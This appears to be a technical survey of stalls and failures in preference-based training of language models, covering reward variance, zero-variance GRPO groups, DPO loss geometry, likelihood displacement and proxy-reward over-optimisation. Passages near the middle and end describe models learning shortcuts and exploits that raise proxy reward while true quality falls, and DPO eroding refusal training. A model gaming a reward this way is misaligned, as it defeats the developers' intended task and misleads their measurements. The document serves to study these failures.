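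The best reward model also depends on the policy being trained. Suppose responses A and B are both good, but one reward model gives a high reward only to A and another only to B. A policy that sometimes writes A but practically never writes B will learn quickly from the first reward model and extremely slowly from the second. The reverse holds for a policy that sometimes writes B but practically never writes A. A benchmark that ranks reward models without considering the policy therefore cannot identify the best one for every policy.

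### Testing reward models as teachers

Razin and colleagues needed a true reward they could compute for their main experiment, so they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human preferences. They trained five more reward models on preferences labelled by ArmoRM, varying the share of training prompts whose responses came from the policy itself, from all to none. A sixth reward kept ArmoRM's ranking of responses but shrank the gaps between their scores. After putting the rewards on the same scale, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on each one for six passes through the prompts.

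| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, 100% of prompts with the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Reward model, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Reward model, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with compressed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

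Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. During the first couple of passes, training on one proxy even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. This lead was temporary, and with longer training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and could start to fall.

After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The correlation was highest, at 0.94, for an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from a handful of rewards, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate but slow to optimise, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general.

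A second experiment used four public reward models, with up to 8 billion parameters, to train several smaller language models. The reward model that produced the highest true reward differed from one policy to another. The reward model with the lowest score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy benchmark, had the highest reward variance for every policy. It produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but because it was inaccurate, the true reward did not rise to match.

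### Groups in which every response earns the same reward

With pass-or-fail rewards, the reward variance on a prompt is p(1 − p), where p is the policy's chance of success. GRPO sees only a sample of G responses, and it gets no reward gradient from a zero-variance group, in which all of them pass or all fail. The chance of such a group is

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

| Chance of success, p | Zero-variance groups, G = 8 | Zero-variance groups, G = 64 |
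|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 99% | 94% |
| 0.01 | 92% | 53% |
| 0.1 | 43% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | practically none |

The figures are the same for p and 1 − p, so a prompt the policy solves 99% of the time is as uninformative as one it solves 1% of the time.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the size of the signal when some responses pass and others fail. If k of the G responses pass, the update is √(k(G − k))/G times a term that contrasts the passing responses with the failing ones. For a group of eight, this factor is zero when no response passes, 0.33 when one passes, and 0.5 when four pass. The maximum is 0.5, so one passing response gives about two-thirds of the maximum weight.

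Zero-variance groups are common. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) logged a GRPO run with groups of eight responses on MATH, a set of competition problems. Of the 16,882 steps, 58.8% produced zero-variance groups. The share rose from 53.6% early in the run to 61.8% late in it.

These groups can still move the policy if the objective includes a KL penalty, but only back towards the reference. *Where Do Test-Time Scaling and Training Fall Short in Individual Stance Prediction?* (2026) describes runs of this kind, in which a model learned to predict individual people's stances. Accuracy rose from 21.4% to 25.0% in the first 150 steps and only to 25.4% in the next 150. Meanwhile, the share of groups with any reward signal fell from 44.0% to 40.3%. The signal was almost as scarce during the early gains as during the plateau, so its scarcity alone cannot explain why accuracy levelled off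 when it did.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends logging the fraction of zero-variance groups from the first step. It helps to count all-correct and all-wrong groups separately, because a rise in all-correct groups means that the policy has mastered its prompts, while a large and steady share of all-wrong groups suggests a stall.

### Resampling and its costs

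The simplest remedy is to discard these groups and draw others. *DAPO* (2025) introduced this as dynamic sampling, which keeps drawing prompts and responses until the batch is filled with groups that contain both passes and failures. In its experiments, the policy reached the same performance in fewer steps. The extra sampling need not slow training much when the longest responses already determine how long each step takes.

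The number of responses that dynamic sampling must draw depends on how difficult the prompts are. If every prompt has a 1% chance of success and groups contain eight responses, the system must draw about 13 groups on average, or 104 responses, to get one group it can use. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) objects more fundamentally that dynamic sampling discards the hard prompts from which the policy has most to learn, and proposes giving those prompts more samples instead. At a 1% success rate, it takes about 230 samples to have a 90% chance of at least one success.

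Results with dynamic sampling also vary. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that accuracy peaked around step 75, and that after that the run with dynamic sampling improved less than the run without it. The paper suggests that the filter may remove correct responses and leave worse ones to be compared with each other. This explanation does not fit the published DAPO rule, which keeps or drops whole groups, so the cause remains unclear.

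Rare successes can also be a problem. If one response in eight succeeds, GRPO gives it an advantage of +2.65 regardless of how the policy reached the answer. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes runs that each trained on a single problem the starting model had failed in all eight attempts. Some runs improved performance on other problems, but many reduced it, sometimes to below the starting level. Rewarded responses to the problems that harmed performance often contained shortcuts. One gave the correct answer to a geometry problem with no reasoning. Sampling more responses can therefore end a stall by giving the policy an exploit to learn.

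### When the policy never succeeds

Resampling cannot help if no response ever succeeds. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studies this case with a graph puzzle. The puzzle lists the connections in a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each, and the model must write the path from the centre to a given tip. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never solved it at the start of training.

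Four methods left the success rate at zero. The first, Dr. GRPO, is GRPO without division by the standard deviation. VinePPO scores each reasoning step by how much it changes the chance of success, but if every continuation fails, every step scores zero. Progress rewards estimate that change with a second model, called a prover. The researchers tried provers that solved 65% and 85% of the puzzles. These gave a non-zero signal for about half the steps or more, but the policy still failed and often degenerated into repeating characters. Best-of-N training, which rewards the policy for at least one success among several attempts, was unstable. All four methods worked on a puzzle with three short branches, which the model solved about 20% of the time from the start.

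Adding easier puzzles to the training set worked, but not with every kind of easier puzzle. When half of the puzzles had five branches of five nodes, Dr. GRPO learned to solve the hard ones too. But puzzles with two branches of five nodes taught the model to check only two branches, and puzzles with five branches of two nodes taught it to look up the answer in the list. In both cases the training reward levelled off near 0.5, because the model solved the easy half and none of the hard half. A mixture of all four kinds succeeded, so a developer does not need to know in advance which kind will help. The experiments used one task and one model, and the researchers deliberately excluded supervised fine-tuning, the obvious alternative.

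Other methods extract a signal from the failed attempts. EP-GRPO compares each token's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference model. Roughly, it makes the tokens that the policy has come to favour less likely in an all-wrong group and more likely in an all-correct group. A related method, RL-ZVP, builds advantages from the policy's uncertainty about each token. EP-GRPO needs no extra samples, and it raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 18.1% to 22.9% for a 3-billion-parameter model and from 27.1% to 30.3% for a 7-billion-parameter model. It also changes token weights in ordinary groups, so it is unclear how much of these gains came from the zero-variance groups. Its signal also doesn't indicate which wrong attempt came closest to a solution.

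Checked intermediate steps do contain such information. In *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a model that solves a problem in fewer than half of eight attempts tries it again with a series of sub-questions. Each correct answer earns partial credit if all the earlier answers are correct. This stage raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy to 65.9%, from 55.8% with ordinary GRPO. However, developers must prepare and check the sub-questions and answers in advance, and every hard problem requires a second round of sampling.

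### Long plateaus and sudden jumps

Some stalls end abruptly. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, offer a theory of why. They analyse a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, which must apply L operations in the right order and earns a reward only if the final result is correct. It can already carry out each operation, but has to learn which one comes next. Let Δ be the probability of the correct result at each step minus that of an unrelated wrong one. The success rate is then approximately Δ^L plus a small amount for lucky guesses, and the reward gradient is proportional to

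Δ^L·(1 − Δ).

For a problem with 50 steps, Δ^L is about 10⁻¹⁵ at Δ = 0.5, 0.5% at Δ = 0.9 and 61% at Δ = 0.99. The reward stays near zero until Δ is close to 1, then rises steeply. At Δ = 0.5 the gradient is less than a trillionth of its size at Δ = 0.9, so a policy trained only on 50-step problems would barely improve.

Shorter problems can help the policy get past the flat stretch because they require the same skill and provide a usable gradient much earlier. If the lengths in the training set increase gradually, each length becomes learnable while the one before it still provides a strong gradient. If the gaps are large, the policy solves the shorter problems almost perfectly before the next length becomes learnable. By then the factor 1 − Δ has made their gradient nearly vanish, and a long plateau follows. Once the success rate on the next length reaches 1%, it climbs to 99% comparatively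 quickly.

The same paper tests this on multiplication with real language models. A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned to multiply three-digit or four-digit numbers with over 90% accuracy within 100 steps, but its accuracy on five-digit numbers stayed at zero for all 1,000 steps. When the training set included every length from three to nine digits, the longer problems became solvable one after another. When it included only three-, six- and nine-digit problems, progress came late, and accuracy on the nine-digit problems was still zero at the end of the run.

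In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to write programs in an invented language for a puzzle game about sorting robots. The model solved none of the test problems in 128 attempts at each, and ordinary GRPO made no progress. The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of tests that each program passed. This reward levelled off after about 100 steps, with the rate of complete solutions still below 1%. When they switched to rewarding only complete solutions, the rate plateaued below 1% for about 450 more steps and then jumped to nearly 100%.

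### Telling a plateau from a permanent stall

Such a jump cannot be predicted from the reward curve. Repeated sampling before training cannot rule one out either, because a model that fails a problem 128 times in a row could still have a success rate of up to about 2%. Sun and colleagues drew 768 responses per step, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would have produced a success about every 13 steps, which is enough for GRPO to keep learning a little. More steps can still train the model unless the rewards in every group have zero variance and nothing else in the training set supplies a gradient. In that case, more steps only add chances of a lucky sample.

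Partial progress is also an unreliable sign that complete solutions will follow. On a harder family of the same robot puzzles, the share of passed tests again rose modestly and levelled off, but complete solutions never appeared. Difficulty alone does not predict which training problems will help. Training first on a family that also involved matching patterns led to near-complete mastery of the original puzzles, but training first on a similarly difficult family that involved reading colours as numbers did not.

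Even when theory predicts that a policy will eventually leave a plateau, the time this takes can be extremely sensitive to the settings. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses a policy that may decline to answer and is penalised for errors. It describes the plateau as "a slow manifold, not a trap", meaning that the policy keeps drifting and eventually leaves. But the time to leave varied by more than five orders of magnitude within a narrow range of one setting, so at the slow end of that range a developer with a fixed budget would run out before the policy left the plateau.

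The theory of sudden jumps suggests measuring the underlying skill instead of the reward. In a 50-step problem, a rise in Δ from 0.5 to 0.8 would show progress even while the success rate stayed near zero. Huang and colleagues could track something similar in their small transformer by checking how often it attended to the correct next operation. On an open-ended task, a developer would first have to know which skill to measure.

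## Stalls in direct preference optimisation

DPO learns from pairs of responses that people have already ranked, so the policy does not have to sample a good response before learning from it. This removes a common cause of stalls in reinforcement learning. The DPO loss function still slows training in some places, but it has no saddle points of its own. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024) nevertheless suggested in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* that DPO can have difficulty escaping saddle points, and later work has repeated the claim.

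### The gradient field

Feng and colleagues describe the policy's progress on a preference pair with two ratios:

x₁ = π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) and x₂ = π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x).

If x₁ = 2, for example, the preferred response has become twice as likely as it was under the reference policy. Every run that starts from the reference policy starts at x₁ = x₂ = 1. In these variables the DPO loss for one pair is

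L = −log(x₁^β / (x₁^β + x₂^β)),

and its derivatives are

∂L/∂x₁ = −β·x₂^β / (x₁·(x₁^β + x₂^β)),

∂L/∂x₂ = β·x₂^(β−1) / (x₁^β + x₂^β).

The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to x₁ is x₂/x₁ times the size of the derivative with respect to x₂. If training raises x₁ and lowers x₂, this ratio falls below 1. Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO makes rejected responses less likely faster than it makes preferred responses more likely. The table gives the values for β = 0.1.

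| Point (x₁, x₂) | ∂L/∂x₁ | ∂L/∂x₂ | Ratio of sizes | Size of the derivative for each log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | −0.050 | 0.050 | 1 | 0.050 |
| (0.01, 1) | −6.13 | 0.061 | 100 | 0.061 |
| (1, 0.01) | −0.039 | 3.87 | 0.01 | 0.039 |

Wherever x₁ and x₂ are positive, the derivative of the loss is negative with respect to x₁ and positive with respect to x₂, so raising x₁ or lowering x₂ always reduces the loss. Both derivatives would have to be zero at a stationary point, so the loss has no saddle points or other stationary points in this region.

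The DPO loss does have slow regions. Doubling both ratios halves both derivatives, so at (100, 100) each has a size of only 0.0005. Feng and colleagues locate the supposed saddle points in this direction, where both ratios are very large. Their plot of the field sets both reference probabilities to 1, so the top corner represents a policy that gives each of two different responses a probability near 1, which is impossible because the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1.

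The slowness at large ratios also depends on the choice of variables. The last column of the table gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the log-probabilities instead. This gradient is the same size for both responses, and gradient descent raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one. At (100, 100) its size is 0.05, the same as at the start, and the hundredfold imbalance in the second and third rows disappears.

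Real networks can still have an imbalance, for a different reason. Dang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *SynPO*, measured gradients while training models to describe videos. Rejected responses consistently contributed more to the gradient than preferred ones as training progressed. One likely cause is that the log-probability of an unlikely token is more sensitive to its logit than that of a likely one. Raising a token's logit by a small amount d raises its log-probability by (1 − p)·d, where p is the token's probability. The increase is 0.1·d when p is 0.9 and 0.99·d when p is 0.01.

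### Where a saddle point could come from

Suppose each response has its own free logit, as in a tabular softmax policy. The normalising constant cancels from log π(y_w) − log π(y_l), which leaves θ_w − θ_l. The DPO loss for each pair is then a convex function of a linear expression in the logits, so the sum over many pairs is also convex. Every stationary point of a convex function is a global minimum, so the loss has no saddle points.

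The two logits move at equal speeds in opposite directions, each at

β·σ(−β·((θ_w − θ_l) − (log π_ref(y_w) − log π_ref(y_l)))).

Under DPO, unlike under policy gradient, a rare response's logit moves as fast as a common one's, provided both responses appear in the preference data. If a response never appears in the data, DPO does not change its logit, however good the response is.

The result extends to some policies with shared parameters, namely log-linear policies, in which each logit is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) proves that, under a mild assumption about the data, the DPO loss for such policies is at its minimum wherever its gradient is zero, because the squared gradient is at least a constant times the gap between the loss and its minimum.

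A neural network's logits are not linear in its parameters, so the DPO loss can have saddle points. Suppose the difference between two logits is the product of two weights, a·b, and the reference policy gives both responses the same probability. At a = b = 0 the gradient of the loss is zero. With β = 0.1, the loss is 0.693 at that point, 0.644 at a = b = 1, and 0.744 at a = 1, b = −1, so the origin is a saddle point. It results from the product of the weights, and almost any other loss on a·b would also have a saddle point there.

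Feng and colleagues report no experiments, so their paper does not show whether DPO runs on large language models pass near such points. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SGDPO*, repeat the saddle-point claim to motivate a modified loss. When their loss compares the two responses, it scores one of them on only a random subset of tokens, which keeps the push on the preferred response larger for longer. Their method scored up to 9.19% higher than DPO in relative terms, but a better score cannot show that ordinary DPO had been near a saddle point. Showing that would require finding parameters at which the whole network's gradient is almost zero, and then measuring whether the loss curves downwards in some direction.

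### When the preferred response loses probability

The DPO loss compares the preferred response with the rejected one, so it can fall while both become less likely, provided the rejected response's log-probability drops more. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They define it as a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while training reduces the loss. When the preferred responses become less likely, other responses must become more likely, and these may be better or worse.

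Displacement cannot happen when a tabular policy trains on a single pair, because the update raises the preferred response's logit, lowers the rejected one's and leaves the others unchanged. It can happen if the responses share parameters. Suppose a model can answer "Yes", "No" or "Never", and training can change only one parameter, s, which represents something like agreement. Raising s by 1 adds 1 to the logit of "Yes", subtracts 1 from that of "No" and subtracts 2 from that of "Never". If the training pair prefers "No" to "Never", DPO raises s because this widens the gap between their logits, even though it also lowers the logit of "No".

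| s | Probability of "Yes" | Probability of "No" | Probability of "Never" | DPO loss, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0.693 |
| 1 | 28.7% | 69.9% | 1.4% | 0.644 |
| 2 | 75.1% | 24.7% | 0.2% | 0.598 |

The loss improves at every step, and the model ends up usually giving the opposite of the preferred answer.

Razin and colleagues observed the same reversal in real models. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. They first fine-tuned the models on the preferred tokens and then applied DPO to a single prompt. When OLMo-1B learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs with different prompts. Much of the lost probability went to forms of "Yes". When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, but the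 gains went to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless.

The effect occurs even with one prompt and one-token answers, where conflicting examples and long responses cannot explain it. Razin and colleagues trace it to the vectors that the model uses to represent tokens. A DPO step moves the model's internal state towards the preferred token's vector and away from the rejected token's. If the two vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels out, and the remaining direction may point towards a third token with a very different meaning.

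For longer responses, they derived a similarity score. To compute it, they summed the model's internal vectors along each response, took the inner product of the two sums, and subtracted the squared length of the preferred response's sum. They then trained models on groups of 512 preference pairs, with scores that differed between groups. The higher a group's scores, the more log-probability its preferred responses lost, while preferred responses in the low-scoring groups gained log-probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had proposed as a warning sign, did not predict the losses.

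The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach two models to refuse unsafe requests, with pairs of responses sampled from each model. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals, so the models mostly learned to prefer one refusal to another. The share of requests refused fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted similarity scores prevented the drop. Adding a supervised term that directly raises the probability of good responses also prevented it, but increased refusals less than filtering the pairs did.

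Displacement is common outside these small set-ups. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows the log-probabilities of preferred and rejected responses both falling in Pythia-410M while the gap between them grows. *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds that displacement also affects test data. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) plots a run in which the preferred response gains probability and then loses it, so a check early in training could miss the problem. Dang and colleagues found that the implicit rewards of both responses fell, especially when the learning rate was high. They note that the original DPO experiments used a rate of 0.000001, about a twentieth of a typical rate for supervised fine-tuning.

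Running DPO for longer does not necessarily correct the problem, because the loss can approach its minimum while the problem remains. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, consider data in which no response appears in more than one pair and each response has its own logit. The loss approaches its minimum as the probabilities of the rejected responses approach zero relative to those of the preferred ones. This can happen even if the preferred responses keep only a tiny positive probability and the rest goes to responses that nobody has ranked. A larger β can change how quickly the policy reaches this outcome, but does not rule it out.

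Fisch and colleagues also analyse a simple model that ignores word order. If it is trained to prefer "the film is good" to "the film is bad", its probability shifts towards "good good good good". Putting more probability on "good" widens the gap between the two responses' probabilities without leading the model to produce the preferred sentence.

### A reference policy that prefers the worse response

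The policy may still give more probability to the rejected response than to the preferred one, even when the preferred response gains probability. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that direct preference optimisation (DPO) can get trapped in this state. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) here means optimising a reward with a KL penalty, the objective from which Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO.

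For any policy π, let

δ(π) = log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x).

The policy prefers the better response when δ is positive. Write δ_ref for the reference policy's value and Δr for the true reward of the better response minus that of the worse one. The optimal policy π∗ of the KL-penalised objective then has

δ* = δ_ref + Δr/β.

It therefore prefers the better response only if

δ_ref > −Δr/β.

If δ_ref = −20, Δr = 1 and β = 0.1, then δ* = −20 + 10 = −10. The worse response is about 485 million times as likely as the better one under the reference policy, and still about 22,000 times as likely under the optimal policy. Small differences per token can produce ratios this large because δ is a sum over all the tokens. For two responses of 100 tokens each, an average difference of 0.2 nats per token gives a δ of −20.

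Yang and colleagues define an undesirable region that contains every policy with δ_ref < δ < 0. A policy in this region has improved on the reference, which lowers the DPO loss, but it still ranks the pair wrongly. They claim that DPO's gradient becomes so weak there that training can get trapped. They also claim that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective only if the condition on δ_ref holds for every pair in the data.

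They also found that the condition failed for 45.5% of pairs with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference policy and β = 0.1. The standard deviation of δ_ref was 46.69, while Δr/β averaged only 0.20, so the reward hardly affected whether the condition held. At β = 0.1, that average implies an average reward gap of 0.02. With a gap that small, people would choose the better response only 50.5% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. If the real gaps are larger, the condition fails less often.

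Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, found a similar proportion of wrongly ranked pairs (δ_ref < 0), about 45%, even with a reference model that had already undergone preference training. They call the weakening of the gradient on these pairs "premature satisfaction".

### How weak the gradient becomes

The gradient weights each pair by σ(−β(δ − δ_ref)). This weight starts at 0.5 for every pair, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) also derives. A bad reference policy therefore does not make the initial gradient small, although Yang and colleagues write that it does. The table shows the worked example as δ rises.

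| δ | DPO loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|
| −20 (reference policy) | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| −10 (optimum of the KL-penalised objective) | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 0 (both responses equally likely) | 0.127 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.049 | 0.05 |

When the policy leaves the undesirable region at δ = 0, the gradient still has about a quarter of its initial weight. If each response has a free logit and people always choose the same response, δ rises at a rate of 2β times the weight. It reaches zero after about 420 units of time, compared with 200 if the weight had stayed at 0.5, so the falling weight roughly doubles the time the policy takes to leave the region but doesn't trap it there.

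The delay grows quickly with the margin by which the reference policy misranks a pair. With δ_ref = −47, about one standard deviation below zero in the data of Yang and colleagues, the weight at δ = 0 is 0.009, and δ takes about 5,700 units to reach zero instead of 470. A run with a fixed budget could easily end before then. In experiments with deliberately damaged reference policies, Yang and colleagues saw the share of pairs in the undesirable region rise from zero and then fall, with more pairs remaining there under DPO than under their own method. This is consistent with slow learning in that region and does not require a stationary point.

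### Whether DPO and RLHF have the same optimum

The second claim depends on how people label the pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 1 means that 73.1% of labels favour the better response. With enough labels for the same pair, the average DPO loss is

−0.731·log σ(z) − 0.269·log σ(−z), where z = β(δ − δ_ref).

The labels that favour the better response push z up with a strength of 0.731·σ(−z), and the others push it down with a strength of 0.269·σ(z). At z = 1 both strengths are 0.197, so they cancel. In the example, z = 1 gives δ = −20 + 1/0.1 = −10, which equals δ*. DPO and the KL-penalised objective therefore have the same optimum for this pair, even though it violates the condition of Yang and colleagues.

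The calculation works for any δ_ref, because z measures only how far the policy has moved from the reference. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) similarly derives that minimising the average loss recovers the true reward, up to a constant for each prompt. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that DPO makes a response more likely when its true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance calculated from the model's implicit rewards, and stops doing so when the two are equal.

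Yang and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they treat the labels differently in the two halves of their proof. They use the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which include labels in both directions, to show that the objectives agree when the condition holds. But they assume that every label for the pair favours the same response when they show that the objectives disagree if the condition fails. Under that assumption, raising δ always lowers the loss, so δ* cannot be the minimum.

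That second argument applies equally to pairs that satisfy the condition. If δ_ref = 0 in the example, then δ* = 10, and the policy prefers the better response. With labels in one direction only, the DPO loss is 0.313 at δ = 10 and 0.127 at δ = 20, so δ* does not minimise it here either. For both reference policies, the two optima agree with enough Bradley–Terry labels and disagree with one-way labels, so the sign of δ* makes no difference. Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the algebraic substitution behind DPO holds whatever the sign of δ*.

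Part of the criticism still holds because preference datasets often contain only one label per pair, so all the data for a pair favour the same response. Fisch and colleagues showed that, for a flexible policy, the loss then has no finite optimum and the result depends on when training stops. Pairs that the reference policy ranks very wrongly are the most likely to still be ranked wrongly at that point. Fisch and colleagues propose training the policy to match the finite reward differences from a separate reward model, which gives each pair a definite target.

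DPO also shares a weakness of the KL-penalised objective. If the reference policy is bad and β is large, even the policy that best optimises the objective may give the worse response a higher probability. In the worked example, δ* is positive only if β is below 0.05. A smaller β or a better reference policy would fix this, but a smaller β also lets the policy move further in response to mistaken labels.

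The equivalence also assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, note that under this model the optimum of some preference objectives does not depend on which responses people compare. If preferences do not follow the model, for example because people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the choice of comparisons can change what the policy learns.

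### Constrained preference optimisation

Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which adds γ times the average δ over the preference pairs to the KL-penalised objective. The coefficient γ sets how strongly the objective rewards a policy for preferring the better responses. The resulting loss for a pair is

−log σ(β(δ − δ_ref) − M), with M = γ·(1/π_ref(y_w|x) + 1/π_ref(y_l|x)).

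The margin M makes the policy move further from the reference before the gradient weakens. In the worked example, the optimum with Bradley–Terry labels becomes δ = −20 + (1 + M)/0.1, which is positive if M exceeds 1. With M = 2, the optimum is δ = 10, and the gradient weight at δ = 0 rises from 0.12 to 0.5.

The formula needs rescaling in practice. For a response with a log-probability of −100, 1/π_ref is about 10⁴³, and a margin that large would keep the gradient weight very close to 1 throughout training. Using an average probability per token would give workable margins.

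The main experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and evaluated it on two benchmarks in which a language model judges answers to users' questions. The table includes SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't use a reference policy.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, win rate | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | Arena-Hard, win rate (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 24.60% | 25.09% | 28.9% (27.2–30.4) |
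| SimPO | 23.48% | 25.91% | 30.0% (27.3–32.3) |
| CPO | 25.15% | 26.57% | 32.6% (30.7–35.0) |

CPO's advantage over DPO is small on AlpacaEval 2 and clearer on Arena-Hard, where their intervals do not overlap, although CPO's interval overlaps with SimPO's. CPO's results are also sensitive to γ. In a separate test with a newer judge, its length-adjusted win rate ranged from 26.3% to 34.0% for γ between 0.10 and 0.40.

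CPO did much better than DPO when Yang and colleagues deliberately damaged the reference policy. They fine-tuned it on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained with DPO or CPO on the remainder. DPO's length-adjusted win rates were 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%, compared with 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3% for CPO. Both methods started from the same damaged model, so the comparison is fair. The results do not show how much of CPO's advantage comes from pairs with a negative δ_ref, because the margin strengthens the push on every pair.

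A simpler change better isolates the pairs that the reference ranks incorrectly. Yuan and colleagues replace δ_ref with zero whenever it is negative and otherwise leave DPO alone, so the gradient weight stays above 0.5 until the policy ranks the pair correctly. They report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, which suggests that negative reference margins do hold DPO back. Yang and colleagues tested the same clipping and obtained a length-adjusted win rate of 23.9%, compared with 34.0% for CPO. Negative targets cannot explain this ten-point difference, because clipping removes them all. The extra push that CPO gives to pairs the reference already ranks correctly may explain it.

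## How true quality falls while the proxy reward rises

A policy that avoids stalls gets better at earning the proxy reward. Whether it also gets better at the task depends on how the proxy and true rewards vary together among the responses it currently writes.

### Why optimisation first helps and then hurts

Recall that the best policy under the KL-penalised objective is proportional to π_ref(y|x)·exp(r̂(x, y)/β), where r̂ is now the proxy reward and r the true one. Lowering β from a very large value traces a path from the reference policy towards one that always writes the highest-scoring response. Write λ = 1/β for the strength of the optimisation. Along this path, for a single prompt,

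d(average proxy reward)/dλ = Var(r̂) and d(average true reward)/dλ = Cov(r, r̂),

where both the variance and the covariance are taken over the current policy's responses. A variance is never negative, so the proxy reward never falls. The true reward rises only while higher-scoring responses also tend to be better ones.

Suppose the reference policy writes a poor response 50% of the time, a good one 49.9% of the time and an exploit 0.1% of the time. Their true rewards are 0, 1 and 0, and their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2.

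| λ | KL divergence (nats) | Share of exploits | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 1.3% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 3.7% | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 9.7% | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| 6 | 2.77 | 44.6% | 1.45 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 5.61 | 85.7% | 1.86 | 0.14 |

At first the optimisation mostly replaces poor responses with good ones, which raises both the proxy reward and true quality. Once few poor responses remain, it mostly replaces good responses with exploits. The proxy does not change during this process, and at the start its mistake affects only one response in a thousand.

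Learned reward models are prone to this kind of mistake. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, explain that strong optimisation moves the policy towards responses that were scarce in the reward model's training data. The score for these responses depends more on superficial features that accompanied quality in that data, such as an authoritative tone.

An imperfect proxy does not always make the true reward rise and then fall. If the proxy overrates every response by the same amount, it still ranks all policies correctly, so it does no harm. In the example, if exploits made up half of the reference policy's responses and the rest were evenly split, the true reward would fall from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) cites an analysis of methods that select among sampled responses. That analysis found four possible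 patterns: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, an immediate decline, and a decline followed by improvement.

### Hackable pairs of rewards

Could a developer choose a proxy that makes such a fall impossible? Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), gave this question a precise form. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the average rewards of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

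J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward and a true reward are unhackable if no switch from one policy to another raises the proxy while lowering the true reward, and hackable otherwise.

The paper's example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it gives a higher reward for cleaning just the attic than for cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, even though the true reward is lower. Counting the bedroom as well makes the proxy unhackable if the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms.

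The two-room proxy is no longer safe if the robot can choose at random. Suppose it cleans all three rooms 45% of the time and none otherwise. Its average proxy reward is 0.9 and its average true reward is 1.35. If it switches to always cleaning only the attic, the proxy reward rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1.

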